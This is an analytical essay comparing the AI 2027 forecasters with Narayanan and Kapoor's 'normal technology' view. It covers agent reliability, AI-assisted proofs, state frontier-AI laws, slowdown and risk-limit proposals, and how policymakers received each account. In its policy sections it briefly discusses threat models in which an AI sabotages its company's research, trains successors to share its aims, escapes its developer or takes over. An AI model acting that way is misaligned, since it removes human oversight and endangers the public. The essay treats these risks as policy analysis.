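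Companies now sell agents for this kind of errand. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through a customer's accounts. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the company opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, says shopping by AI agents is rising rapidly. But customer numbers don't show how often the agents make mistakes, and a customer who checks the booking before paying can catch many of them. The signatories had said that AI would be reliable enough to be useful where a person can check the work, but they were much less confident about settings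 that require a very high degree of assurance.

Google researchers (Kelly et al., 2026) measured the kind of unreliability the signatories had in mind. In *Humanity's First Exam*, they gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when a question counted only if the model got it right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions.

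The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already failed, so AI fails on it more often than in ordinary use. The types of errors are more informative than the failure rate. Mistakes in visual perception were 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text. This weakness is relevant to booking a flight, because an agent using a website designed for people often has to rely on what it sees on the screen.

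Small error rates also add up over a long task. Suppose booking a flight takes 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 97% of the time. If it never notices its mistakes, it completes the booking only about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). To succeed on 99% of bookings, it would have to get each step right about 99.95% of the time. Agents that notice and correct their errors would do much better, which is why Cotra thought that learning to do so might close most of the reliability gap.

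The evidence so far is consistent with this part of point 4, but almost any evidence would be, because the signatories said only that AI might still fail in 2029. Even an agent that booked every flight perfectly next year wouldn't prove them wrong. It would mainly count against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that the flaws would last much longer.

### Strong AGI before 2029

The signatories also expected that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 would probably still look basically as it did in 2025, with people employed to do most things. The AI 2027 forecasters agreed "only barely". Their medians at the time were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

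A year later, Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the authors of an update that put a 35% to 65% chance on Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028. To see whether this contradicts the joint statement, one has to compare the milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Compared with strong AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | Virtually everything top humans can do, as well as they can, but faster and cheaper | |
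| Superhuman AI Researcher | Replace the best human researchers at an AI company | Much narrower |
| TED-AI | Match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Nearly the same |
| Superintelligence | Do virtually all cognitive tasks much better than the best humans | More demanding |

The forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 doesn't by itself conflict with point 4, because such an AI might be poor at law or medicine. TED-AI is much closer to strong AGI. Lifland and colleagues describe it as able to automate all white-collar work, and the joint statement describes strong AGI as "humans in the cloud", which also suggests work done on a computer. TED-AI need not be cheaper than the experts it matches, so it could arrive somewhat before strong AGI.

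The dates also differ, since the update's range stops at the end of 2027 and point 4 includes 2028. The forecasters at the top of the range already think TED-AI will probably arrive before 2029. A forecaster at the bottom gives it a 35% chance of arriving before 2028. To reach about 50% by the end of 2028, that forecaster would need to give it only a 23% chance of arriving during 2028 if it hadn't come earlier (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.23 ≈ 0.5). It would be odd for anyone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 to put that chance lower.

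Point 4 therefore no longer describes what the forecasters believe, at least if nobody slows AI down. Their November forecasts apply only under that condition, which the joint statement did not include.

The debate is now easier to judge because the two sides disagree strongly about the near term. If companies continue at full speed and 2029 begins without anything like strong AGI, the AI 2027 forecasters will have been too aggressive, though their forecast of 35% to 65% allows for that outcome. If strong AGI arrives by then, Narayanan and Kapoor will have failed the test they agreed to in point 2.

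### Discovering new science independently

The signatories also predicted that in early 2029 AIs would not be able to "independently discover new science". Two results in mathematics have tested this much sooner than they expected. In May 2026, an OpenAI model resolved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points (Kai Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Exactly six months later, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude.

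The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It holds that all the zeros that matter lie on a single vertical line. In October, an OpenAI model proved a weaker version, which rules out zeros in part of the region where they might have been. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math* that under this version, the usual estimate of how many primes there are below x is wrong by at most roughly x^(7/8), compared with roughly x^(1/2) under the full hypothesis. For primes up to 10²⁴, the maximum error would be around 10²¹ under the weaker version and around 10¹² under the full hypothesis.

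The Riemann proof is correct. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), within a day dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted it. By 26 November Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines.

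Whether any of this counts as *independent* discovery depends on what people contributed. In the weaker sense of the word, people may give the AI a problem, but it has to supply all the ideas. In a stronger sense, it would also have to decide which problems deserve attention and recognise an important result when it found one. The joint statement doesn't say which its authors meant. These four cases from 2026 differ a good deal:

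| Result | Who chose the problem | Who found the argument | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture disproved, July | A mathematician suggested it | Alpöge, using Claude Fable 5 | Independent mathematicians |
| More zeros shown to lie on the line, August | Nobody asked for this result | Claude | Mathematicians and Lean |
| 372 open problems, October | OpenAI posed about 4,000 | An OpenAI model, mostly from single prompts | Lean, for 42% of the results |
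| Riemann hypothesis, November | Alpöge | Alpöge and Claude | Lean |

The Riemann proof is the most famous of these, but it isn't the best example of independence. In Alpöge's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he saw how to combine two quite different ideas, one of them itself new, in a simplified setting, then guided the work towards the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge was also involved in the disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra, and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* notes that he thanked another mathematician for suggesting the problem.

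The August result is much closer to independent. Anthropic reports that Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner told it to try again. Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work. Sumner mostly just sent messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

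Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%, but it didn't prove the hypothesis itself. It combined several existing lines of research in a way nobody had before. It then searched 54 papers to check that the result was new, proved it again from scratch and wrote it up. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians studied and validated the paper, but they didn't supply the ideas.

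OpenAI's October release suggests that this was not a fluke. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal model, and Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of them came from one prompt to one agent. Leech and colleagues calculate that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on ChatGPT's Pro service. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems in the release and proved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The model made no such progress on about nine-tenths of all the problems it attempted. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check how much help the model received on the rest.

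In the weaker sense, AI has already discovered new mathematics independently. The signatories expected that it still wouldn't be able to about two and a half years later. Unlike the rest of point 4, this part can't come true later, because AI will presumably still have the ability in 2029.

Narayanan and Kapoor could defend the prediction by taking "independently" in the stronger sense, because people chose to attack the Riemann hypothesis and chose which 4,000 problems to pose. Their August essay found that agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, which includes deciding what to investigate. The zeros result weakens this defence a little, because Claude found and pursued something nobody had asked for, though only after a person had directed it to the general area.

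They could also say that they didn't count mathematics, where a computer can check the results, as science. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including AI research. Kai Williams thinks it is also possible that the ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and code, so that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The prediction may well hold for laboratory science, where an AI needs people or robots to run its experiments.

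A more radical defence is that AI hasn't really discovered anything. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and that it should give them insight. The Riemann proof doesn't yet meet this standard. Rubinstein's (2026) *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* is a 265-page draft guide written with the help of three AI systems, but it still rests on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

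Their argument is a good reason to want better explanations, but a less convincing reason to say that nothing has been discovered, since mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true. People have also understood at least one of the other proofs. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists have unpacked OpenAI's October proof of the weaker hypothesis, from which most of the full hypothesis's consequences already follow. They found that the proof connects well-known concepts in surprising ways but introduces no new ones. That fits Narayanan's suspicion that AI is better at recombining ideas than at inventing them, though much good human science also consists of recombining ideas.

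The signatories were not alone in expecting slower progress. Kai Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026. The error is notable because the AI 2027 forecasters, who expect faster progress than almost anyone, also signed the prediction.

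### As big as the internet

In point 5, the signatories say AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, though their explanation says only that it *could* be. They admit this is hard to make precise, and they give neither a date nor a way to measure it. They illustrate the claim with what the internet did to travel agents, banks, newspapers and shopping.

The point sets only a minimum. It would hold if AI raised productivity a little each year for 40 years, or if superintelligence covered the Earth with robot factories by 2032. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI eventually to automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical work after the Industrial Revolution. The AI 2027 forecasters expect AI to go very quickly from being as important as the internet to being the most important technology ever developed.

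Point 5 rules out only AI being a passing fashion or a minor convenience. It can't help anyone choose between the two accounts, and showing that it was wrong would take decades, because the internet's effects took that long to appear.

### The promised metrics

The signatories ended by saying they were working together on metrics that would show early which of the two futures was coming, and told readers to "stay tuned". Narayanan and Kapoor had already mentioned several efforts to find indicators both sides would accept, and thanked the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a nonprofit, for its part in them.

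In 2026 the two sides used different evidence in their analyses. The forecasters tracked time horizons, revenue and the speed of AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor relied on close studies of what agents could and couldn't do. Each side measured what was important under its own theory, so both could easily feel confirmed.

A shared metric would have to move differently in the futures that AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology predict. Ordinary benchmark scores would not (see point 3). The gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work is more promising. If Epoch AI repeated its test every few months with new tasks, the forecasters should expect models to match its employees by about the end of 2027, while Narayanan and Kapoor should expect new kinds of failure to keep appearing as old ones disappear.

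Some outcomes would still be hard to classify. A reader of the joint statement asked how the forecasters would interpret a 2027 in which AI handled 60% to 70% of AI research tasks while people remained essential for new ideas. By the forecasters' definition, such an AI would not be a Superhuman AI Researcher, and Narayanan and Kapoor would call the situation normal. But it is also roughly what the forecasters expect shortly before an intelligence explosion, so any metric would have to measure whether the remaining 30% to 40% was shrinking, and how fast.

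## The policies both sides accept, and where agreement ends

The last five points of the joint statement cover policies the signatories thought sensible whichever account of AI turns out to be right. Two months earlier, Alexander had written in the AI Futures Project reply that many of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations mirrored his own group's, and had called the pair "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". Much of the remaining disagreement is over whether governments should slow AI development and what evidence would justify doing so.

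### The same policies for different reasons

Both sides agree in point 7 that current AIs should not have autonomous control over critical systems. The Asterisk article gives data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies and government decision-making as extreme cases. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this because they want people to stay in charge of AI generally, and to widen a system's access only as it proves itself. The forecasters worry more specifically that an AI with enough control over a company's research could sabotage it or train the next model to share its own aims. Point 7 covers only current systems, so the forecasters can still favour handing over control later.

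Under point 8, the developers of the most advanced AI would have to disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they think their systems are safe. Independent auditors would evaluate each system during training and at the end. Whistleblowers would get stronger protection, and outside researchers would get *safe harbours*, which protect them from legal action for testing a company's AI in good faith. Narayanan and Kapoor want these policies mainly because they produce evidence. They write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that very little is known about how criminals actually use AI, partly because the main database of AI incidents relies on news reports. The forecasters expect companies to be using the most dangerous AI internally before anyone outside has seen it, so the public would depend on auditors and employees to find out about it.

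Both sides also want more technical expertise in government (point 9). Narayanan and Kapoor think good defence depends on it, because AI companies can't protect a hospital's computers or screen orders for dangerous materials, and somebody has to coordinate the organisations that can. The forecasters want officials who can measure AI capabilities well enough to judge when research is becoming too dangerous.

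Readers of *AI 2027* would perhaps least expect its authors to sign point 10, which says that it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor support it because they don't think the benefits of AI will arrive automatically. They cite a 2000 American law that built trust in online business by making electronic signatures valid, and 2016 rules for small drones, after which drone use grew rapidly. The forecasters care more about what people learn by using AI, and about giving defenders good tools. Another of their reasons, which the statement doesn't mention, is that computing power used to serve customers isn't available for training more powerful models.

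In point 11, both sides agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. *AI 2027* depicts something close to this. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will happen, but they concede little by agreeing, because secrecy would also hinder the ordinary oversight they favour.

The two sides' different reasons for supporting audits affect how often audits would need to happen. A yearly audit could be enough to inform the public about a product's risks, but catching an intelligence explosion would require almost continuous auditing, because in *AI 2027* only about a year separates automated coding from superintelligence.

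### What three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that covers part of this list. California's governor signed SB 53 in late September 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it was the first state law designed to address potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois became the third state when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The joint statement can't have prompted SB 53, which is more than a month older, and Illinois based much of its law on the other two (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The overlap between these laws and the list is therefore not evidence that the statement influenced legislators.

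California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Most of the Illinois law takes effect the same day, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the rules on safety frameworks and audits take effect later.

| Measure in the joint statement | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
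|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI control of critical systems | No | No | No |
| Published safety measures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes, stronger than California's |
| Safe harbours for outside researchers | No | No | No |
| Government expertise | Yearly state review of new evidence | Register of large developers | State agency receives audit reports |
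| Help for beneficial diffusion | Plan for a public computing cluster, if funded | No | No |
| Public disclosure of how much research AI does | No | No | No |

The laws match the statement most closely on transparency. For example, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, a developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments before releasing a new model and say what part outside evaluators played. Illinois goes furthest on whistleblowers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an anonymous channel through which large developers must send monthly updates to employees who raise a concern.

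Illinois is also the only one of the three states to require audits. The auditors must understand the safety of advanced models and have no financial conflict of interest, and the company must publish a redacted version of their report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. They check whether the company has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. Under the joint statement's proposal, auditors would evaluate the AI itself while the company is still training it. A developer that followed a weak safety plan could pass the Illinois audit and still have a dangerous model.

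Congress has done less. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures both camps want. Several bills would change that. Fist, Khan and colleagues describe two from the summer of 2026 in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a set of proposals from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Both bills cover models that a company uses only internally. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model has shown, unprompted, that it can automate AI research or greatly speed it up. This reporting requirement is much closer to point 11 than anything in the state laws.

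Fist and his colleagues also want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. They would let it place staff inside AI companies. Both sides could support the funding under point 9, though they would probably disagree about what the staff should do if they found something alarming.

### Resilience and nonproliferation

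Narayanan and Kapoor sort policies for resilience into four groups. They say three are "no regret", meaning they would help whatever happens to AI. These include support for the free press, early warning systems, legal protection for researchers and expertise in government. The fourth group, which includes open model releases and having several regulators instead of one, would help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligence harder to control. The joint statement draws heavily on the no-regret groups and recommends neither open releases nor multiple regulators.

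*Nonproliferation* covers policies that limit who can get powerful AI, such as licences to build it, bans on open models and export controls on chips. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could enforce such limits for long, because many organisations already know how to build AI. It also needs no physical material that is as hard to replace as the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons. They also think the attempt would do harm. If only a few companies could build advanced models, those companies would gain power, and only their researchers would have the access that serious safety work needs. Thousands of products would depend on the same few models, so one flaw could expose them all. Computers had this problem in the 2000s, when nearly all of them ran Microsoft Windows and worms spread through them.

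*AI as Normal Technology* also argues that nonproliferation encourages complacency. A government that relies on keeping a model out of the wrong hands may neglect its other defences, leaving it with little protection if somebody steals the model.

In the AI Futures Project reply, Alexander called part of this a strawman, because his group doesn't recommend banning open models while leaving companies alone, and he thought hardly any safety group does. He expects companies' models to become dangerous long before open ones. He wrote that real proposals mostly limit what companies can do or involve treaties between countries. In his view, these have fewer trade-offs because they reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misaligned AI, and also improve open models' position against the big companies.

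He also disputed that wider access makes a society more resilient. He asked whether a government that wanted to tighten financial sanctions quickly after a terrorist attack would find it easier with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

The bank example works well for cases where the government needs to stop something. It works less well where defenders need to keep going after a failure, because one collapse hurts a country with three banks more than a country with 300. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly have the second kind of case in mind. Alexander's correction about open models is fair, and it removes much of the conflict. A rule that slows every leading company equally doesn't reduce the number of companies, so most of the argument about single points of failure doesn't apply to it. But the forecasters haven't always avoided concentration. In the slowdown ending of *AI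 2027*, the government redirects computing power using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the same law as an example of the unilateral action that makes nonproliferation tempting.

In a May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list three features that make a government intervention "extraordinary": acting on harm that is expected but not yet seen, restricting people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypassing the normal democratic process. They argue that an intervention needs more justification the more of these features it has. They don't oppose every intervention. They consider American export controls on chips a modest step, and think that voluntary testing before a model's release could give defenders useful time.

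Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about where restrictions would lead. They ask supporters to say in advance whether they would accept limits on open models, approval for every new release or controls on where researchers can travel. They cite encryption as a warning, because the US government once restricted exports of encryption software, pressed for a way to read private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

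### What Narayanan and Kapoor would do instead

Most of the 2026 essay's own proposals concern hackers and biological weapons. Governments would pay for AI-assisted security testing of schools, hospitals and power grids, which can't afford the testing that technology companies do for themselves. They would also reward people who find faults in a wider range of software. To guard against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and similar products, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in the defences by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI.

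Narayanan and Kapoor cite precedents for this. For years, automated tools have been better than people at finding some kinds of software fault. The tools were free for anyone to use, and defenders used them routinely. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites in the early days of the internet, and that government action might have reduced the damage. They also admit that resilience requires many agencies to work together, which the US government does badly.

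These measures are sensible even if AI progress stalls, but they are much less useful against the danger that most worries the forecasters. Better security at a hospital might limit what a misaligned AI could do after escaping from its developer, but it wouldn't help anyone detect that the developer had lost control. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to rely on the audits and disclosures in the joint statement for that.

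### The forecasters' plans for a slowdown

On 5 August 2026 five of the forecasters proposed four main options for the US government to control the speed of AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls these ideas tentative, the product of about a week's work.

The simplest policy is a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. The authors see the pause as a stopgap.

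Their next option would require a company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making its AI more capable. A company that had been using half its compute to make its AI more capable would have to cut that share by 90%. Since regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from other research, the company would have to publish the results and most of the code from its safety share. If it cheated by using this share to make its AI more capable, it would pay for all the research and then have to give its rivals the results.

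To close a loophole, companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or records of how customers use the models. On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, this could be the most damaging part of the plan, because companies would lose the feedback from real use that makes products safer and more useful.

The third option would limit AI's role in AI research. Companies could use a model for this work only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. Customers would then usually get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it. The rule would have more effect the faster AI improves. If the length of task AI can do doubles every three months, a nine-month-old model can do tasks only one-eighth as long as the newest model can. If it doubles once a year, the older model can do tasks about 60% as long. The authors note that people who doubt rapid self-improvement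 may be open to this rule because, if they are right, it would have less effect.

The last option is a legal limit on risk, which the forecasters consider the best option if a government could run it well. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to keep it below about 1% a month. The 1% figure comes from an example in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating coding to surpassing top experts. The forecasters put the risk of takeover in that example at 75% if development continues at full speed, and think regulation could reduce it to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies each running a 1% monthly risk for 18 months would create a total risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42%.

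That calculation works only if the dangerous period still lasts 18 months. If the rules extended it to 30 months, the same limit would allow a total risk of about 60%, and keeping the total to 40% would require a limit closer to 0.6% a month. The authors themselves call the threshold "enormously high", since American aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

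The AI 2027 forecasters expect a slowdown in the United States alone to gain at most about a year. American models are some four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods, so the forecasters estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting access to AI gains only a few months. The two estimates are fairly close, but they lead to opposite advice. Narayanan and Kapoor would use the time to build defences and wouldn't give up much to extend it. The forecasters think even a year could greatly reduce the risk if it came while AI was taking over research.

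The AI 2027 team is confident that aggressively slowing AI development would be good once companies have something close to an Automated Coder. Its members disagree about whether to slow it that much today, but all of them want the government to start with a moderate trial slowdown.

A longer delay would need an international agreement like the deal in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under that deal, the American and Chinese governments make their countries' AI research public, partly so that each can check on the other. They also agree to what AI Futures Project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", because chips left idle during the agreement could power a very fast takeoff if the deal collapsed.

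| Proposal | What the joint statement already supports | What goes beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Making AI available to customers | Stopping all work on more capable AI |
| Compute minimums | Openness about safety, wider use of AI | Capping the compute for other research |
| Older models for AI research | Watching automated research | Restricting it before any harm occurs |
| Monthly risk limit | Independent assessors | Giving estimates of catastrophe legal force |
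| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Openness about AI development | Delaying superintelligence by ten years |

Narayanan and Kapoor don't seem to have answered either plan in detail. *At a glance* lists their most important essays up to August 2026, and no title refers to Plan A or to slowing AI development. Readers have to infer their views on the plans from what they wrote earlier.

Narayanan and Kapoor would almost certainly reject the monthly risk limit, because they have argued that nobody can estimate such probabilities well enough to base policy on them. The AI 2027 forecasters concede that under such a limit, a government could use the assessors' subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked, whereas a compute minimum would apply to all companies equally. Narayanan and Kapoor also fear this kind of abuse, and cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

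The rule about older models has a better chance of agreement. It would be precautionary, but if Congress passed it, it wouldn't have the other two features of an extraordinary intervention. It would restrict the companies doing the automated research, which would be directly responsible if the research went wrong. It is also the part of the plan closest to Narayanan's idea of regulating a fully closed loop of self-improvement, though it would apply well before the loop closed.

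### The companies ask for brakes

In 2026 some of the people building advanced AI also began asking for a way to slow down. In June, Anthropic said that AI companies, including itself, should prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case their models start building their own successors (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatures from employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (count from The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive both signed, and Anthropic endorsed the letter as a company (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

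The letter asks for less than many headlines suggested, and its wording is careful and slightly vague, as Fortune (2026) points out. It says the world lacks the tools to pace AI progress deliberately, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of this, because developing tools restricts nobody and they count international cooperation among their no-regret policies. The forecasters wrote their August proposals in response to the letter, describing how governments might use such tools.

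Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the companies want government help because any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* likewise says that democratic governments, not any single company, should decide the pace of AI. The Trump administration was unreceptive. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the Treasury responds that America can't pause because China won't.

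Companies leading a race stand to gain from rules that freeze everyone's position, so their support for a slowdown doesn't show that it would be good for the public. Their support does make some of the joint statement's measures easier to achieve. By early December, Mowshowitz (2026) was reporting in *AI #197* that OpenAI would allow some form of embedded evaluators, and that Anthropic's chief executive had set out five things AI legislation should include and described steps the company was already taking. Embedded evaluators are close to what the forecasters want, and they would also satisfy much of point 8. But a company can withdraw voluntary access if the findings become inconvenient.

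### A company that tells only its regulator

To see how far the agreement goes, suppose a company tells regulators, but not the public, that AI now does most of its research.

This might be legal in California. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of AI, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. These summaries are submitted confidentially and are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the text published by Plural, a service that tracks legislation. The public would see the company's general safety framework, with trade secrets removed, but might not learn what the assessments found.

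The joint statement goes further. Under point 11, information about the latest capability trends, safety incidents, and methods of alignment and control must reach the public quickly, not only a regulator. The list doesn't mention how much research AI does, but a company could hardly describe its capability trends honestly without including that. Point 8 would have auditors evaluate the models during training, and point 9 would require a regulator with enough expertise to understand the company's reports.

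The statement is less clear about whether disclosure should be compulsory. Point 8 says developers "should be required" to be open about their safety measures, while point 11 says only that information "needs to flow". Fist and his colleagues want companies to publish their progress in automating research, and think the public interest outweighs commercial secrecy, but would legally require them to disclose only information about managing the risks. Under this proposal, which is compatible with point 11, the company in the example could stay silent without breaking any law.

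Commercial secrecy is a weak excuse for withholding figures on AI's share of research work, because a company could report, for example, that AI does 70% of its research tasks without revealing how. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some such figures. The forecasters want all AI research made public under an agreement with China, but even they think it would be less desirable for the United States to do so alone.

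Point 7 might also apply, depending on what people at the company still do. AI does not control the company if people choose the projects, allocate the computing power and approve each new model, even if it does a lot of the work. But if they routinely accept whatever the AI recommends, it may have the control that both sides ruled out, even though people are formally in charge.

None of the five points requires the company to slow down once it has told everyone, but the forecasters would add that requirement. A company whose research is mostly automated is probably close to having an Automated Coder, so they would put auditors inside it and either limit its research compute or make it use older models for research. They would also want the government to start negotiating with China.

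Narayanan and Kapoor would probably first ask what "most of its research" meant. AI might be doing most of the tasks the company can easily count while people do the work that connects them. Narayanan and Kapoor would want independent evaluators to find out, and they would want people to keep checking the work at several stages. They would also spend public money on defences elsewhere. They would resist using the announcement to justify licences or a ban on open models. If the evaluators found that people no longer had a real part in the research, Narayanan's comments on closed loops suggest he would support regulating it, though he hasn't said how.

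The two sides would therefore disagree most about the period when AI does most, but not all, of the research. The forecasters want restrictions to begin in that period, which they expect to be short. If it lasts only a few months, a quarterly report to the state might arrive too late to be much help, and a yearly audit might miss it entirely.

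## How policymakers received the two accounts

Policymakers have read or heard both accounts, but it is hard to show that either one changed what a government did. An official may read a document or hear its author present it, cite it in public, adopt its terms, or change a policy because of it, and these are easy to confuse. The last is the hardest to prove, since governments often reach similar conclusions for other reasons. If a policy resembles one of the accounts, that doesn't show that the account influenced it, or even that officials had read it.

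| Example | Account it might reflect | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vance's interview, May 2025 | *AI 2027* | He read it and mentioned it in public |
| House hearing on China, June 2025 | *AI 2027* | Shared terms, which are older than the scenario |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Normal technology | Resemblance |
| Narayanan's World Bank presentation | Normal technology | An official audience heard it |
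| Sanders's bill, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | A shared term, with a different policy |
| Senate hearing, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | Senators heard its main argument |
| RAND's strategies, 2025 to 2026 | Both | Resemblance |

### The vice president's reading

The best-known reader of *AI 2027* in government is Vice President JD Vance. On 15 May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on his podcast, *Interesting Times with Ross Douthat*, in an episode titled *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Six days later, the podcast released Douthat's interview with Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). They discussed what worries Vance about AI, and Vance said he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest but hadn't listened to the podcast. He didn't name Kokotajlo or the scenario.

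Douthat also asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The same dilemma drives the race in *AI 2027*, so he evidently understood the problem. But American officials were worrying about Chinese competition long before the scenario came out, so his answer doesn't show that the scenario changed his mind.

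By September 2026 Vance sounded warier of AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) contrasts his remarks on a Christian podcast with the administration's enthusiasm for deregulation and data centres. He was uneasy about people treating AI as a person and about certain uses of it. These concerns had little to do with automated research, so they are poor evidence that he was still thinking about the AI 2027 scenario.

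### What members of Congress picked up

In June 2025, less than three months after *AI 2027* appeared, members of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party discussed AGI and superintelligence at length. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, who was drafting an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and obey the laws that apply to people. Representative Jill Tokuda called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats.

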